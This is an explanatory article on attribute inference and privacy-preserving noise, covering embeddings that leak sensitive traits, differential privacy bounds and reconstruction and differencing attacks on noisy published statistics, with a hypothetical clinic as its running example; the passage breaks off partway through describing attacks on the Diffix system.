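# Noise as a defence against attribute inference, and how informed adversaries exploit it

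## What is attribute inference, and how is noise meant to prevent it?

Attribute inference means guessing a trait that a person has not disclosed, such as sex, illness or political view, from other data about that person. For example, someone who reads a doctor's note about a chronic cough and nicotine patches can make a good guess about whether the patient smokes, even if the box marked "smoker" is blank. Organisations that publish statistics or share records often defend against such guesses by adding random numbers, called noise, to what they release. The noise should obscure details about individuals but preserve patterns across many people. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the noise and the system that produced the data.

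In membership inference, a related attack, the attacker tries to learn only whether a person's record was in a dataset. Re-identification attaches a name to an unnamed record, and full reconstruction recovers the whole record. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, define attribute inference for records used to train a machine learning model. The attacker has part of such a record and uses the model to fill in the rest. Researchers also use the term when the person's data was not used to train a model and the attacker works from a released statistic or record.

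European regulators treat inference as a privacy failure in itself. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) names three criteria for anonymous data in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026): no record isolation, no linkage and no inference. The board adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and opened them to comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

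### Three places for the noise

A hypothetical clinic has 940 patients, 188 of whom smoke. The clinic wants to share data from its patients' notes with outside researchers without revealing who smokes. An attacker wants to know whether one patient, Anna, smokes.

The clinic could add noise to a published total. If it publishes the exact figure of 188 smokers, an attacker who knows the habits of the other 939 patients, 187 of whom smoke, can subtract and learn that Anna smokes. Suppose the clinic first adds a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ (the noise scale). The subtraction then gives 1 plus an unknown number if Anna smokes, and just the unknown number if she does not. The attacker's best strategy is to guess "smoker" whenever the result exceeds one half. If Anna was equally likely to be a smoker or a non-smoker beforehand, that guess is right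 with probability Φ(1/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 69% at σ = 1 and 52% at σ = 10. An error of about ten in a total of 188 is tolerable for many purposes, and it almost completely hides whether Anna smokes.

The clinic could instead add noise to each patient's record, for example by flipping a quarter of the entries in the smoking column at random. A researcher who knows the flipping rate can still estimate the overall share of smokers, but nobody can be sure that Anna's own entry is true. More elaborate schemes work on pictures. In *Adjustable Privacy using Autoencoder-based Learning Structure*, Jamshidi, Veisi and colleagues (2023) compress a photograph of a face into 1,024 numbers. They separate the feature that the recipient needs, such as whether the person is smiling, from the rest, add noise to the rest, and turn the result back into a picture.

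Or the clinic could run each note through a neural network, add noise to the numbers that come out, and share only those.

### Embeddings, and why they contain more than their task requires

An embedding network, or encoder, is a neural network that turns an input such as a text, a face or a voice into a list of numbers, called the input's embedding or representation. A text encoder gives passages with similar meanings similar embeddings, so a search engine can compare two documents by comparing their embeddings, and a small program can sort documents by topic using only their embeddings. Adding noise to an embedding usually means adding a separate random number to each entry in the list.

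People can't read an embedding, so they are tempted to treat it as safer than the text it was made from. Song and Raghunathan (2020) warn against this in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*. This matters in hospitals. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vectors Are Not Neutral* that a system that summarises patients' notes may store or share its embeddings under different access rules from those that protect the notes.

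Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that such lists contain unintended traits. They trained networks on narrow tasks, such as telling men's faces from women's, then simulated an attacker who sees only the embedding of a new input. The attacker can run the encoder and has a separate collection of inputs labelled with the hidden trait. The attacker passes these inputs through the encoder, trains a small second network to predict the trait from their embeddings, and applies that network to the target's embedding. The table compares the accuracy of this prediction with that of always guessing the most common answer.

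| What the network was trained to predict | Hidden trait | Commonest answer | Guess from embedding | Guess after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% |
| Gender, from a face | Identity, among 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Mortality risk above zero, from health records | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Identity, among 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% |

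Song and Shmatikov call this overlearning. Correlation between task and trait hardly explains it, since gender and race were almost unrelated in the face data (a correlation of 0.035, where 1 is perfect). Even gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race revealed the race of new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy.

The last column shows results for "censoring", in which the designer trains the encoder against a simulated attacker so that the encoder learns to drop the trait. This helped a little with race and hardly at all with age. On tweets, it also cut the network's accuracy on its intended task from 76% to 58%. An attacker who learned to translate censored embeddings back into uncensored ones regained some accuracy, reaching 59.4% on race. Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, but their results are more mixed than that. On photographs of places,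 a different censoring method cut the attacker's accuracy in guessing the exact type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the 1.4% of blind guessing, while accuracy on the indoor-or-outdoor task fell by less than two points.

To find the cause, Song and Shmatikov compared the layers of a network trained to predict gender with those of a network trained to predict the hidden trait. The lower layers had learned very similar features early in training. Features general enough to tell men from women are evidently useful for many other tasks, and the training objective does not penalise the network for keeping them. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that complex training data pushes networks towards such general features. They also found that a gender classifier trained on 500 people had moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50.

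Those networks were small, but the effect persists in current ones. Bajar and colleagues tested five publicly available encoders on brain scans and predicted each patient's recorded sex from the embedding alone. With an encoder trained on brain scans, the predictions were 90.9% accurate in a dataset of 150 people and 95.5% accurate in one of 69, compared with 50% for random guessing. With an encoder trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was still 78.9% and 87.2%. The study also shows why attribute inference needs to be treated separately from re-identification. In the larger dataset, the encoder that was worst at matching two scans of the same patient matched only 14% of scans, but its embeddings still predicted sex with 86% accuracy.

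The case closest to Anna's clinic gave a weaker signal. Liu and colleagues embedded hospital notes with a language model and tried to predict each patient's recorded race from the embeddings. The five racial groups were equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They retrained the model to hide race in the embedding of the input's last word-piece, and accuracy from that embedding fell to about 20%. Accuracy from the average of the embeddings across the whole input was still about 32%.

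A test that uses too simple a guesser can miss information that remains in the data. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), a study of encoders for medical images, altered embeddings to stop linear classifiers, which weight each number and add up the results, from detecting age. Those classifiers then did no better than chance, but a small neural network could still distinguish patients over 60 from the rest, scoring 0.60 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

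### What the attacker knows

Noise that defeats one attacker may do little against another who knows more. The least dangerous attacker, which Jamshidi and colleagues call a weak adversary, is unaware of the defence. This attacker trains a model on ordinary data and applies it to altered data without adjusting for the noise. Defeating a weak adversary is little evidence that the noise hides the trait. A model trained on clean embeddings may fail on noisy ones simply because they differ from its training data, even if the trait can still be inferred from them.

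A noise-aware attacker knows the type and scale of the noise but not the random values drawn. This attacker can work out which clean embeddings could plausibly have produced a noisy embedding from the clinic. It can also add the same kind of noise to any clean embeddings it has before training on them.

An encoder-aware attacker knows all this and can also run the embedding network on inputs of their choice. To attack the clinic, they would collect notes about known smokers and non-smokers, pass them through the encoder, add the kind of noise the clinic uses, and train a model on the result. Jamshidi and colleagues' strong adversary does the equivalent with their picture-altering system. The collection can be small. Song and Raghunathan gave their attacker 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, and with one family of encoders it outperformed earlier methods of identifying authors among hundreds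 of candidates by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Some encoder-aware attackers have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the network and read its outputs. Others have white-box access, meaning they also have the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour. They can use these to work out how any change to the input would alter the embedding. Salem and colleagues note that an attacker with black-box access may be able to copy the model by querying it, which would give the attacker white-box access to the copy. If the encoder's weights are public, any attacker can have white-box access.

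An adversary may also know other people's data. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, study an "informed adversary" who knows every record in a dataset except one, together with the model trained on it and the training method. The attacker who knew the habits of 939 patients was of this kind. Balle and colleagues concede that the assumption is unrealistic, but adopt it because a defence that holds against this adversary also holds against weaker ones, and because this is the attacker implicit in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, study published totals and assume a weaker attacker, who knows the target's other attributes and has a similar dataset to learn from, but does not know everyone else's records.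 Because this attacker knows less, a successful attack is more alarming, but a failed one gives less assurance that a better-informed attacker would also fail.

The attacker knows the method in all but the weakest of these cases. Security analysis generally assumes this and treats only the random draw as secret. Methods become known because staff move on, companies publish their code, and, as Balle and colleagues observe, a determined adversary can reverse-engineer a model shipped inside a product. Honest users also need the details, because a researcher who does not know σ cannot say how far off a total may be.

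The random noise has to stay secret and unpredictable. If the method had no randomness, an informed adversary could run it twice, once with Anna as a smoker and once as a non-smoker, and see which result matches the release. The same attack works if the clinic's software seeds its random number generator with a fixed value in public code, because the adversary can regenerate the noise and subtract it.

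### How to measure success

An attacker who calls every patient in the clinic a non-smoker is right 80% of the time but has learned nothing, so accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Salem and colleagues recommend measuring the attacker's advantage, (p − G)/(1 − G), where p is the attack's accuracy and G is the accuracy of guessing from prior knowledge alone. An attack that is correct for 85% of the clinic's patients has an advantage of 0.25. Of the results above, guessing race from the gender classifier (62.2% accuracy) and guessing identity from it (33.7%) have almost the same advantage, at 0.34 and 0.33. The best result on brain scans has an advantage of 0.91, while guessing race from averaged hospital notes has an advantage of 0.15.

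Always guessing the most common answer sets a low baseline, G, if the attacker could have done better from general knowledge, such as how smoking varies with age. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning the sensitive attribute at random before they compute the totals, so only the totals can help the attacker guess it.

An attack's average accuracy also doesn't show how exposed the most vulnerable people are. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first can expose anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure the share of true cases an attack finds (the true positive rate) when it may wrongly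 flag very few of the other people (a low false positive rate), such as one in a thousand. One simple attack they examined was 60% accurate but found no true cases under that limit. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes this way of reporting as the convention in recent work on membership inference. It suits the inference of hidden traits equally well.

Mao and colleagues, using US Census Bureau data, report a true positive rate of 0.14 at a false positive rate of 0.001. At those rates, an attacker would correctly identify about 26 of the clinic's 188 smokers and mistake about one of its 752 non-smokers for a smoker. Nearly every patient on the attacker's list would smoke, even though overall accuracy would be 83%, barely above the 80% achieved by calling everyone a non-smoker.

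## What does differential privacy promise about a hidden attribute?

Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the clinic's total limited an attacker to 52% accuracy in guessing whether Anna smokes. That calculation covers one release and one attacker, who began with even odds. Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any attacker can learn about one person from a release, whatever the attacker already knows and however they use the release. The limit does not cover what they can learn about Anna from patterns that hold across the population.

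### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. The clinic's records with Anna as a smoker and the same records with Anna as a non-smoker are neighbours. A randomised procedure M, which researchers call a mechanism, satisfies ε-DP if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The inequality must hold in both directions, so no output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. At ε = 0, the output is independent of Anna's data. The ratio can reach 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5, and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

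Some authors instead define neighbours as datasets that differ by the presence or absence of one record. That definition suits membership inference, while the one in which Anna's data changes suits attribute inference. The two definitions can give different values of ε for the same noise.

A looser version, (ε, δ)-DP, adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability of violating the guarantee, and report that machine learning researchers typically set it far below one divided by the number of records. This is because a larger δ can allow full records to leak. At the clinic, a mechanism that published each patient's full record with probability 0.001, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy (0, 0.001)-DP but expose about one of the 940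 patients.

### How much noise a total needs

The noise has to be large enough to hide the largest change that one person's data can make to the result, which is called the sensitivity, Δ. A count of smokers has a sensitivity of 1. A sum of cigarettes smoked per day, with each patient's entry capped at 60, has a sensitivity of 60 and needs 60 times as much noise for the same ε.

The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with density exp(−|x|/b)/(2b). Setting b = Δ/ε gives ε-DP. For the clinic's count at ε = 1, b is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so the published total is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

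Suppose the noise is +0.6 and the clinic publishes 188.6. The attacker knows that 187 of the other patients smoke. If Anna smokes, the noise must have been 0.6, which has density 0.274. If she does not, it must have been 1.6, which has density 0.101. The ratio is e, about 2.7, which is the most that ε = 1 allows. Every published total above 188 gives the same ratio in favour of "smoker", every total below 187 gives it in favour of "non-smoker", and totals in between are less informative.

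The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from a bell curve instead. For ε below 1, the textbook formula σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives (ε, δ)-DP, so the clinic's σ = 10 corresponds to ε of about 0.48 at δ = 0.00001. Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0, because the evidence for one hypothesis about Anna grows without limit as the published total moves away from 187.5. For any chosen ε, some very improbable totals give stronger evidence than ε allows, and δ accounts for them.

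For a list of numbers, designers scale Gaussian noise to the greatest straight-line distance that one person's data can move the whole list. That distance can be large for an embedding, so it needs far more noise than a count.

### Further processing and repeated releases

No calculation on a DP release can weaken its guarantee unless it also uses the original data. If an attacker applies a function to the release, any set of results corresponds to some set of releases, and the definition already limits the probability of every such set. Because of this property, called post-processing, the clinic can round 188.6 to 189 without reducing privacy, and an attacker who runs the total through a denoising algorithm or a neural network remains subject to the same limit.

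Further releases from the same data weaken the guarantee. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. If the clinic publishes its count 100 times, with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 each time, the combined ε is 10. The noise in a single release has a standard deviation of about 14, but the attacker can reduce it to about 1.4 by averaging all 100. The ε values also add up across 100 different totals if Anna's record can affect every one.

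Addition overstates the loss when there are many releases, because their noise rarely favours the same conclusion every time. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, set out the alternative known as advanced composition. In exchange for a small δ, k releases at ε each have a combined ε of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

For the clinic's 100 releases, this gives ε = 5.9 at δ = 0.00001, instead of 10. As they point out, tighter accounting does not itself change the noise, and the real protection depends only on the noise. If a designer uses it to add less noise for the same stated ε, people get less privacy.

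### Central, local and metric DP

In central DP, a trusted collector holds everyone's true data and adds noise to the results. In local DP, the mechanism randomises each person's data before it leaves them, and any two possible inputs count as neighbours. Flipping a quarter of the entries in the smoking column meets the local definition with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because a smoker's entry reads "smoker" with probability 75% and a non-smoker's with probability 25%. If the clinic does the flipping, patients still have to trust the clinic, but recipients see each entry as they would if patients had flipped their own.

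Local DP is much less accurate than central DP. An estimate of the number of smokers from the 940 flipped entries has a standard deviation of 27, compared with 1.3 for the total with Laplace noise at the same ε. Capano and colleagues note that the error of a local count grows with the square root of the number of people, while that of a central count stays constant. They report that one system Google used to collect usage data under local DP failed to detect a signal common to a million users, despite billions of reports.

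Metric DP weakens local DP by letting the permitted ratio grow with the distance d(x, x′) between two inputs, from e^ε to e^(ε·d(x, x′)). Two notes that differ by a word may be hard to tell apart, while two on different subjects remain easy to distinguish. The ε in metric DP therefore means little without the distances. If changing Anna's status from non-smoker to smoker would move a note 8 units, ε = 1 per unit permits the same ratio between the two versions as ordinary local DP at ε = 8.

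### From ε to the chance of a correct guess

Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on what an attacker can come to believe about Anna. The attacker's odds that she smokes, after seeing the release, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

Pr[release | Anna smokes] / Pr[release | Anna does not smoke].

DP keeps this ratio at or below e^ε. If the probability that Anna smokes was p beforehand, it can therefore rise to at most p·e^ε/(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when the odds were even.

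| ε | Highest probability from 1 in 2 | From 1 in 5 | From 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 21.6% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 40.5% | 0.027% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 97.4% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.98% | 68.8% |

A binary trait with even prior odds is the easiest thing to infer, and at ε = 5 or more DP promises almost nothing about it. The same ε can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. At ε = 10, an attacker trying to identify one value among a million equally likely ones has at most a 2.2% chance of being right. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) notes that advanced attempts to reconstruct training data have failed against models trained with ε between 100 and a billion. But later attacks could succeed, and reconstructing a whole record is much harder than guessing one binary trait. The word "private"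 on a product therefore means little without the value of ε and what it protects. The US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such claims.

The limit holds even if the attacker knows the embedding network. Suppose the clinic passes Anna's note through an encoder, adds noise that satisfies local DP, and releases the result. Whether Anna smokes does not determine her note, so the attacker has to consider many possible notes by smokers and many by non-smokers. They can run the encoder on each note and calculate how likely it is to produce the observed embedding. But any smoker's note is at most e^ε times as likely to produce that embedding as any non-smoker's note, so the same bound applies to the averages over the two groups. The definition already allows for an attacker who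 can do this calculation exactly. Swanberg and colleagues explicitly give their attacker the full specification of the mechanism, its output and the distribution from which the data came. All this assumes that the designer has calculated the sensitivity correctly, which is harder for an embedding than for a count.

Their framework also covers attacks on many people at once. If each of 940 patients has a 50% chance of having a trait, an attacker who guesses for all of them could expect to get 470 right by chance, and at most 687 right at ε = 1.

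However, they require people's records to be independent of one another. Suppose the attacker knows that either everyone in Anna's household of four smokes or no one does. Her smoking then changes the clinic's total by four, the permitted ratio becomes e^(4ε), and at ε = 1 the attacker can become 98% sure. A similar problem arises if the mechanism protects individual documents rather than people. If Anna has ten notes on file and the clinic applies ε = 1 to each, her own ε may be as high as 10.

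### Tighter bounds for the same noise

The table gives the highest confidence that any single output could justify. An attacker's average success is often much lower, and ε describes some mechanisms poorly. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use a fuller description called the trade-off function, f. Imagine an attacker trying to tell which of two neighbouring datasets produced a release. For each false positive rate α, f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any test can achieve. They prove that an attacker's success rate is at most

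1 − f(baseline),

where the baseline is the success rate of the best guess without the release. The same expression covers attribute inference, data reconstruction, and a form of re-identification in which the attacker tries to describe the target closely enough to single them out. Their attacker is the informed adversary, who lacks only one record and has a prior distribution over it.

The limit on an attacker's accuracy depends on how it is calculated, even when the noise is the same. For the clinic's total with σ = 10 and an attacker with even prior odds, converting the noise to ε and δ, and then to accuracy, gives a limit of 62%. The trade-off function gives 54%. Kulynych and colleagues derive a tighter bound for traits with only two values, which gives 52%, the accuracy of the best possible attack.

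They found the same in the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau's state-level release has ε = 10.6, and by a standard calculation an attack could improve on its baseline by more than 99 percentage points. Using the trade-off function lowers this to 52 points in the worst case. This more precise accounting also lets designers add less noise for a given risk. When Kulynych and colleagues trained a language model to classify the sentiment of texts and capped an attack's gain at 15 points, the more precise accounting raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

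They also report that an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would gain less than 0.001 points from the census release. This small gain offers limited reassurance, because guessing "healthy" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time. Even a release that named everyone who is ill could add only 0.01 points. Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could understate its risk by choosing a baseline that is too low.

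### Inference from patterns in the population

These limits all apply to the attacker's gain over what they could have guessed without the release. They assume the attacker already knows how smoking relates to everything else in a record. Real attackers may not know this and may learn it from the release. To such an attacker the records are not independent, because each patient's record is evidence about the general pattern, which is in turn evidence about Anna.

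Dwork (2011) illustrates the point with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would rise even if the study left out her data, so the harm comes from the finding and not from her participation. The finding also helps her by leading her to join a programme to give up smoking. DP limits the harm that comes from taking part. It does not stop people from learning that smoking causes cancer, because that would defeat the purpose of the study.

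An imputation baseline lets an experiment separate the two kinds of harm. Imputation means filling in missing values from the values that are present, and the baseline is the accuracy an attacker can reach this way without the protected release. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared this baseline with attacks on neural networks. They trained one kind of network on Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and another on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000. Each training set had 50,000 records.

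Earlier attacks extracted little or no information from the model. In the census data, two attacks that relied on the model's confidence in its predictions identified a person's race correctly 6% of the time. Always guessing the most common race was correct 78% of the time, and imputation was correct 82% of the time.

Jayaraman and Evans then set a harder and more realistic task. The attacker received 10,000 training records with one attribute missing, and had to pick the 100 people most likely to have a particular minority value, either Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data or Asian race in the census data. The attacker also had between 50 and 5,000 complete records of other people, from which to learn how that attribute related to the others. Imputation used only these complete records. A new white-box attack also used them to find the ten neurons in the network whose activity correlated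 most strongly with the attribute, then ranked the targets by those neurons' activity.

The last column shows the same white-box attack on networks trained with DP, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Each percentage is the share of the 100 chosen people who had the attribute.

| Attribute, and its share of all records | Records the attacker had | Imputation | White-box attack | White-box attack, DP training |
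|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, 28% | 5,000 | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Hispanic, 28% | 500 | 39% | 52% | 48% |
| Hispanic, 28% | 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |
| Asian, 6% | 5,000 | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| Asian, 6% | 500 | 25% | 82% | 85% |
| Asian, 6% | 50 | 55% | 67% | 76% |

With 5,000 records, the attacker did better by ignoring the network. With fewer, the network gave the attacker an advantage by providing information about the population that the attacker lacked. The size of that advantage is uncertain, at least in the census data, because imputation did much worse with 500 records than with 50, which suggests that the imputation model was poorly tuned for small samples.

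DP training did what the definition requires, but it did not stop the attack. Against the DP-trained hospital network, the attack inferred the hidden attribute correctly for 49% of the people it chose from the training data and 48% of those it chose from elsewhere. For the census network, the figures were 88% and 89%. Being in the training data therefore made no appreciable difference to anyone's exposure. DP training also reduced the hospital network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%.

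In the census data, DP training may even have helped the attacker. The average correlation between the ten chosen neurons and Asian race rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Jayaraman and Evans tested nine combinations of the number and source of the attacker's records, and the attack improved in seven of them, by up to 18 points. They suggest that noise can strengthen the link between some neurons and a sensitive attribute even as it obscures the effect of any single record. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlations varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between runs, most of the improvements were small, and the hospital data showed no significant change in correlation.

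Another experiment shows how little an individual can do about this kind of inference. Jayaraman and Evans looked for Hispanic patients whom imputation rated unlikely to be Hispanic but whom the white-box attack picked out with a high score. They found about 39 per run, removed them from the training data and retrained the network. About 23 of them remained exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed.

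Researchers disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation. Some hold that learning about populations is simply science. Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the pattern is already public, because the model then adds nothing. When the pattern is not public, they argue that releasing the model creates a real risk, and that the person harmed has no reason to care which kind of inference was responsible. Both positions are compatible with the mathematics of DP. An organisation that wants to prevent such inferences has to limit what it releases about the population, which DP for individual records does not do. Local DP has the same gap if an attacker can gather many people's noisy records and learn the pattern from them.

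### Protecting only some attributes

Ordinary DP hides every part of a person's record, which adds more noise than needed if only one part is sensitive. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes feature DP, which treats part of each record as public. The designer chooses a function Ψ that extracts the public part, and two datasets count as neighbours only if the records in which they differ have the same public part. For photographs of cars, Ψ might return everything except the licence plate. The mechanism must then make it hard to tell one plate from another on the same car.

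The attacker in their analysis knows the rest of the dataset, the public part of the target's record and the distribution of the hidden part given the public part. The attacker's success rate is at most 1 − f(baseline), as in the work of Kulynych and colleagues, but the baseline is now the success rate of the best guess someone could make after seeing the public part. Feature DP protects against attribute inference as well as ordinary DP with the same parameters does. It may not limit membership inference at all, because the public part may identify its owner. They give the example of a photograph of the Batmobile, from which anyone can guess whose car it is without seeing the plate.

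Feature DP allows more accurate models because only part of the training signal needs noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues separated out the part that depends only on public features and added noise to the rest. They trained image generators on photographs of animals' faces and treated a blurred copy of each photograph as public. At ε = 8, a standard measure of how much the generated images differ from real ones fell from 286.7 with ordinary DP to 101.9 with feature DP. By the simple formula, though, ε = 8 would let an attacker with even prior odds on a binary trait become 99.97% certain.

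Choosing what to make public is also difficult. If a program that finds licence plates misses one, that plate counts as public and has no protection. Even a division without mistakes can fail to protect the hidden part if the public part predicts it. If the clinic protected the box marked "smoker" but treated the rest of each note as public, Anna's nicotine patches would reveal that she smokes, and the attacker's baseline would be close to certainty before the clinic released anything else.

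## Can noise in published totals be undone?

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides Anna's smoking well if the clinic publishes a single total. But statistical agencies publish thousands of totals, and some organisations let analysts request as many as they like. Each total narrows down what the hidden data could be a little further. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that enough totals will reveal almost everyone's secret unless the error in each is large.

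### How many answers, and how much error

An attacker knows who is in a dataset of n people and wants to learn whether each person has a certain trait. The attacker can name any group of these people and ask how many have the trait. Each answer is wrong by at most E.

In the simplest version, the attacker asks how many smokers are in every possible group of patients, then searches for a way to label each patient "smoker" or "non-smoker" that comes within E of every answer. The true labelling passes this test, so the search always finds one. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain why the result must be nearly right. One of the groups the attacker asked about consists of all the smokers wrongly labelled non-smokers. The true number of smokers in this group is its full size, but the labelling implies zero. The answer was within E of both numbers,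 so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to non-smokers labelled as smokers, so at most 4E labels are wrong.

If E is 5% of n, the attacker labels at least 80% of people correctly. That is a large gain over guessing for a trait that half of them have, but at the clinic, where 20% of patients smoke, calling everyone a non-smoker would also be 80% accurate. If E is 9, or about 1% of the clinic's 940 patients, the attacker mislabels at most 36 of them and so labels at least 96% correctly.

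Nobody could ask about all 2^940 groups of patients, so in Dinur and Nissim's practical attack, the attacker asks about random groups. The number of questions grows only in proportion to n, but the answers must be more accurate. If a labelling is wrong about w people, its count of smokers in a random group will typically be off by at least roughly √w, even if errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The count from a labelling that passes the test can be off by at most 2E, so w cannot be much larger than E². The attack therefore works if E is well below √n, which is about 31 for the clinic. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the labelling quickly by allowing fractions between 0 and 1 and then rounding them.

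The proofs assume nothing about the error except its size, so they apply to rounded totals as well as noisy ones. They also require that the attacker can ask varied enough questions. According to Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, counts of people who share several attributes, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, are varied enough. The counts in a simple histogram are not, and DP can protect them with error far below √n. The researchers also warn that data can resist reconstruction and still not be private. Suppose a publisher discards a random half of the records and answers every question from the rest. No attacker can recover the discarded half, but the answers may reveal everything about the half that was kept.

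### Subtracting and averaging

An attacker who wants information only about Anna can use a simpler method. Suppose one branch of the clinic has these six patients. Its database answers queries about them but withholds any count below two.

| Patient | Age | Village | Smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50s | Ashby | Yes |
| Ben | 30s | Ashby | No |
| Carla | 30s | Ashby | Yes |
| David | 20s | Ashby | Yes |
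| Ella | 30s | Thorpe | No |
| Farid | 50s | Thorpe | Yes |

The attacker knows that Anna is the only patient from Ashby in her fifties. The database won't answer a query about how many people of that description smoke, but it will report that Ashby has three smokers and that two of them are not in their fifties. In this differencing attack, the attacker subtracts the second count from the first and learns that Anna smokes.

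Noise makes the difference less reliable. If each answer has fresh noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between two answers has noise with standard deviation σ√2. At σ = 10, an attacker who began with even odds would guess Anna's status correctly only 51% of the time.

The attacker can then exploit composition by repeating both questions. Averaging n independent answers reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n, because positive and negative errors tend to cancel. Asking each question 100 times raises the attacker's accuracy to 64%, 1,000 times to 87%, and 10,000 times to above 99.9%.

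An attacker can use the answers more efficiently by requesting totals for random groups, because each total provides information about half the patients. Suppose the attacker obtains totals for 10,000 random groups of the clinic's 940 patients, each with fresh noise at σ = 10, and uses least squares to find the labelling that fits them best. That labelling would be about 99% accurate, by a standard calculation. This attack needs half as many answers as the 10,000 repeated subtractions, and it infers every patient's label instead of only Anna's.

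A DP system prevents this by capping total ε and refusing further questions once analysts reach the cap. Designers who want to allow unlimited questions have tried giving a repeated question the same noise every time, so that averaging achieves nothing. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) describes how attackers can get around this by rewording the question if the noise depends on its wording. "Aged over 49" and "aged 50 or more" select the same people but would receive different noise. The designer can respond by making the noise depend on which people match the question, so that equivalent wordings get the same noise.

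That creates a new weakness, because two questions get the same noise if they select the same people and different noise if their groups differ only by Anna. An attacker who can tell whether the noise has changed can tell whether Anna is in the group.

### The attacks on Diffix

Diffix is a system that the startup Aircloak developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It sits between analysts and a private database and allows unlimited questions. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018) notes that Aircloak advertised Diffix as compliant with European data protection law and said that the French regulator had found its anonymity adequate.

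*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes the "sticky" noise that Diffix used at the time. Every condition in a question, such as "age = 52", adds two random numbers to the answer, each with variance 1. The static number depends on the condition's wording and a secret key, and the dynamic number also depends on the identities of everyone who matches the whole question. The noise in an answer to a question with h conditions therefore has variance 2h. Diffix also withholds counts below a threshold that varies slightly at random around four.

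The **differential attack** uses two counts. Suppose the attacker knows five facts about Anna, and no other patient matches her on all five. The attacker asks how many non-smokers match her on the last four facts, then how many of those differ from her on the first.

If Anna smokes, she is in neither group, so the two groups are identical. When the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, the true counts cancel, and so does the noise from the conditions the questions share. Only the two random numbers from the extra condition remain, so the difference comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 2.

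If Anna does not smoke, she is in the first group but not the second, so the true counts differ by 1. The shared static noise still cancels, but the dynamic noise does not, because the groups are different. The two questions share five conditions (four facts and "non-smoker"), so ten dynamic random numbers remain, five from each question, along with the two from the extra condition. The difference between the two answers now follows a bell curve centred on 1 with variance 12.

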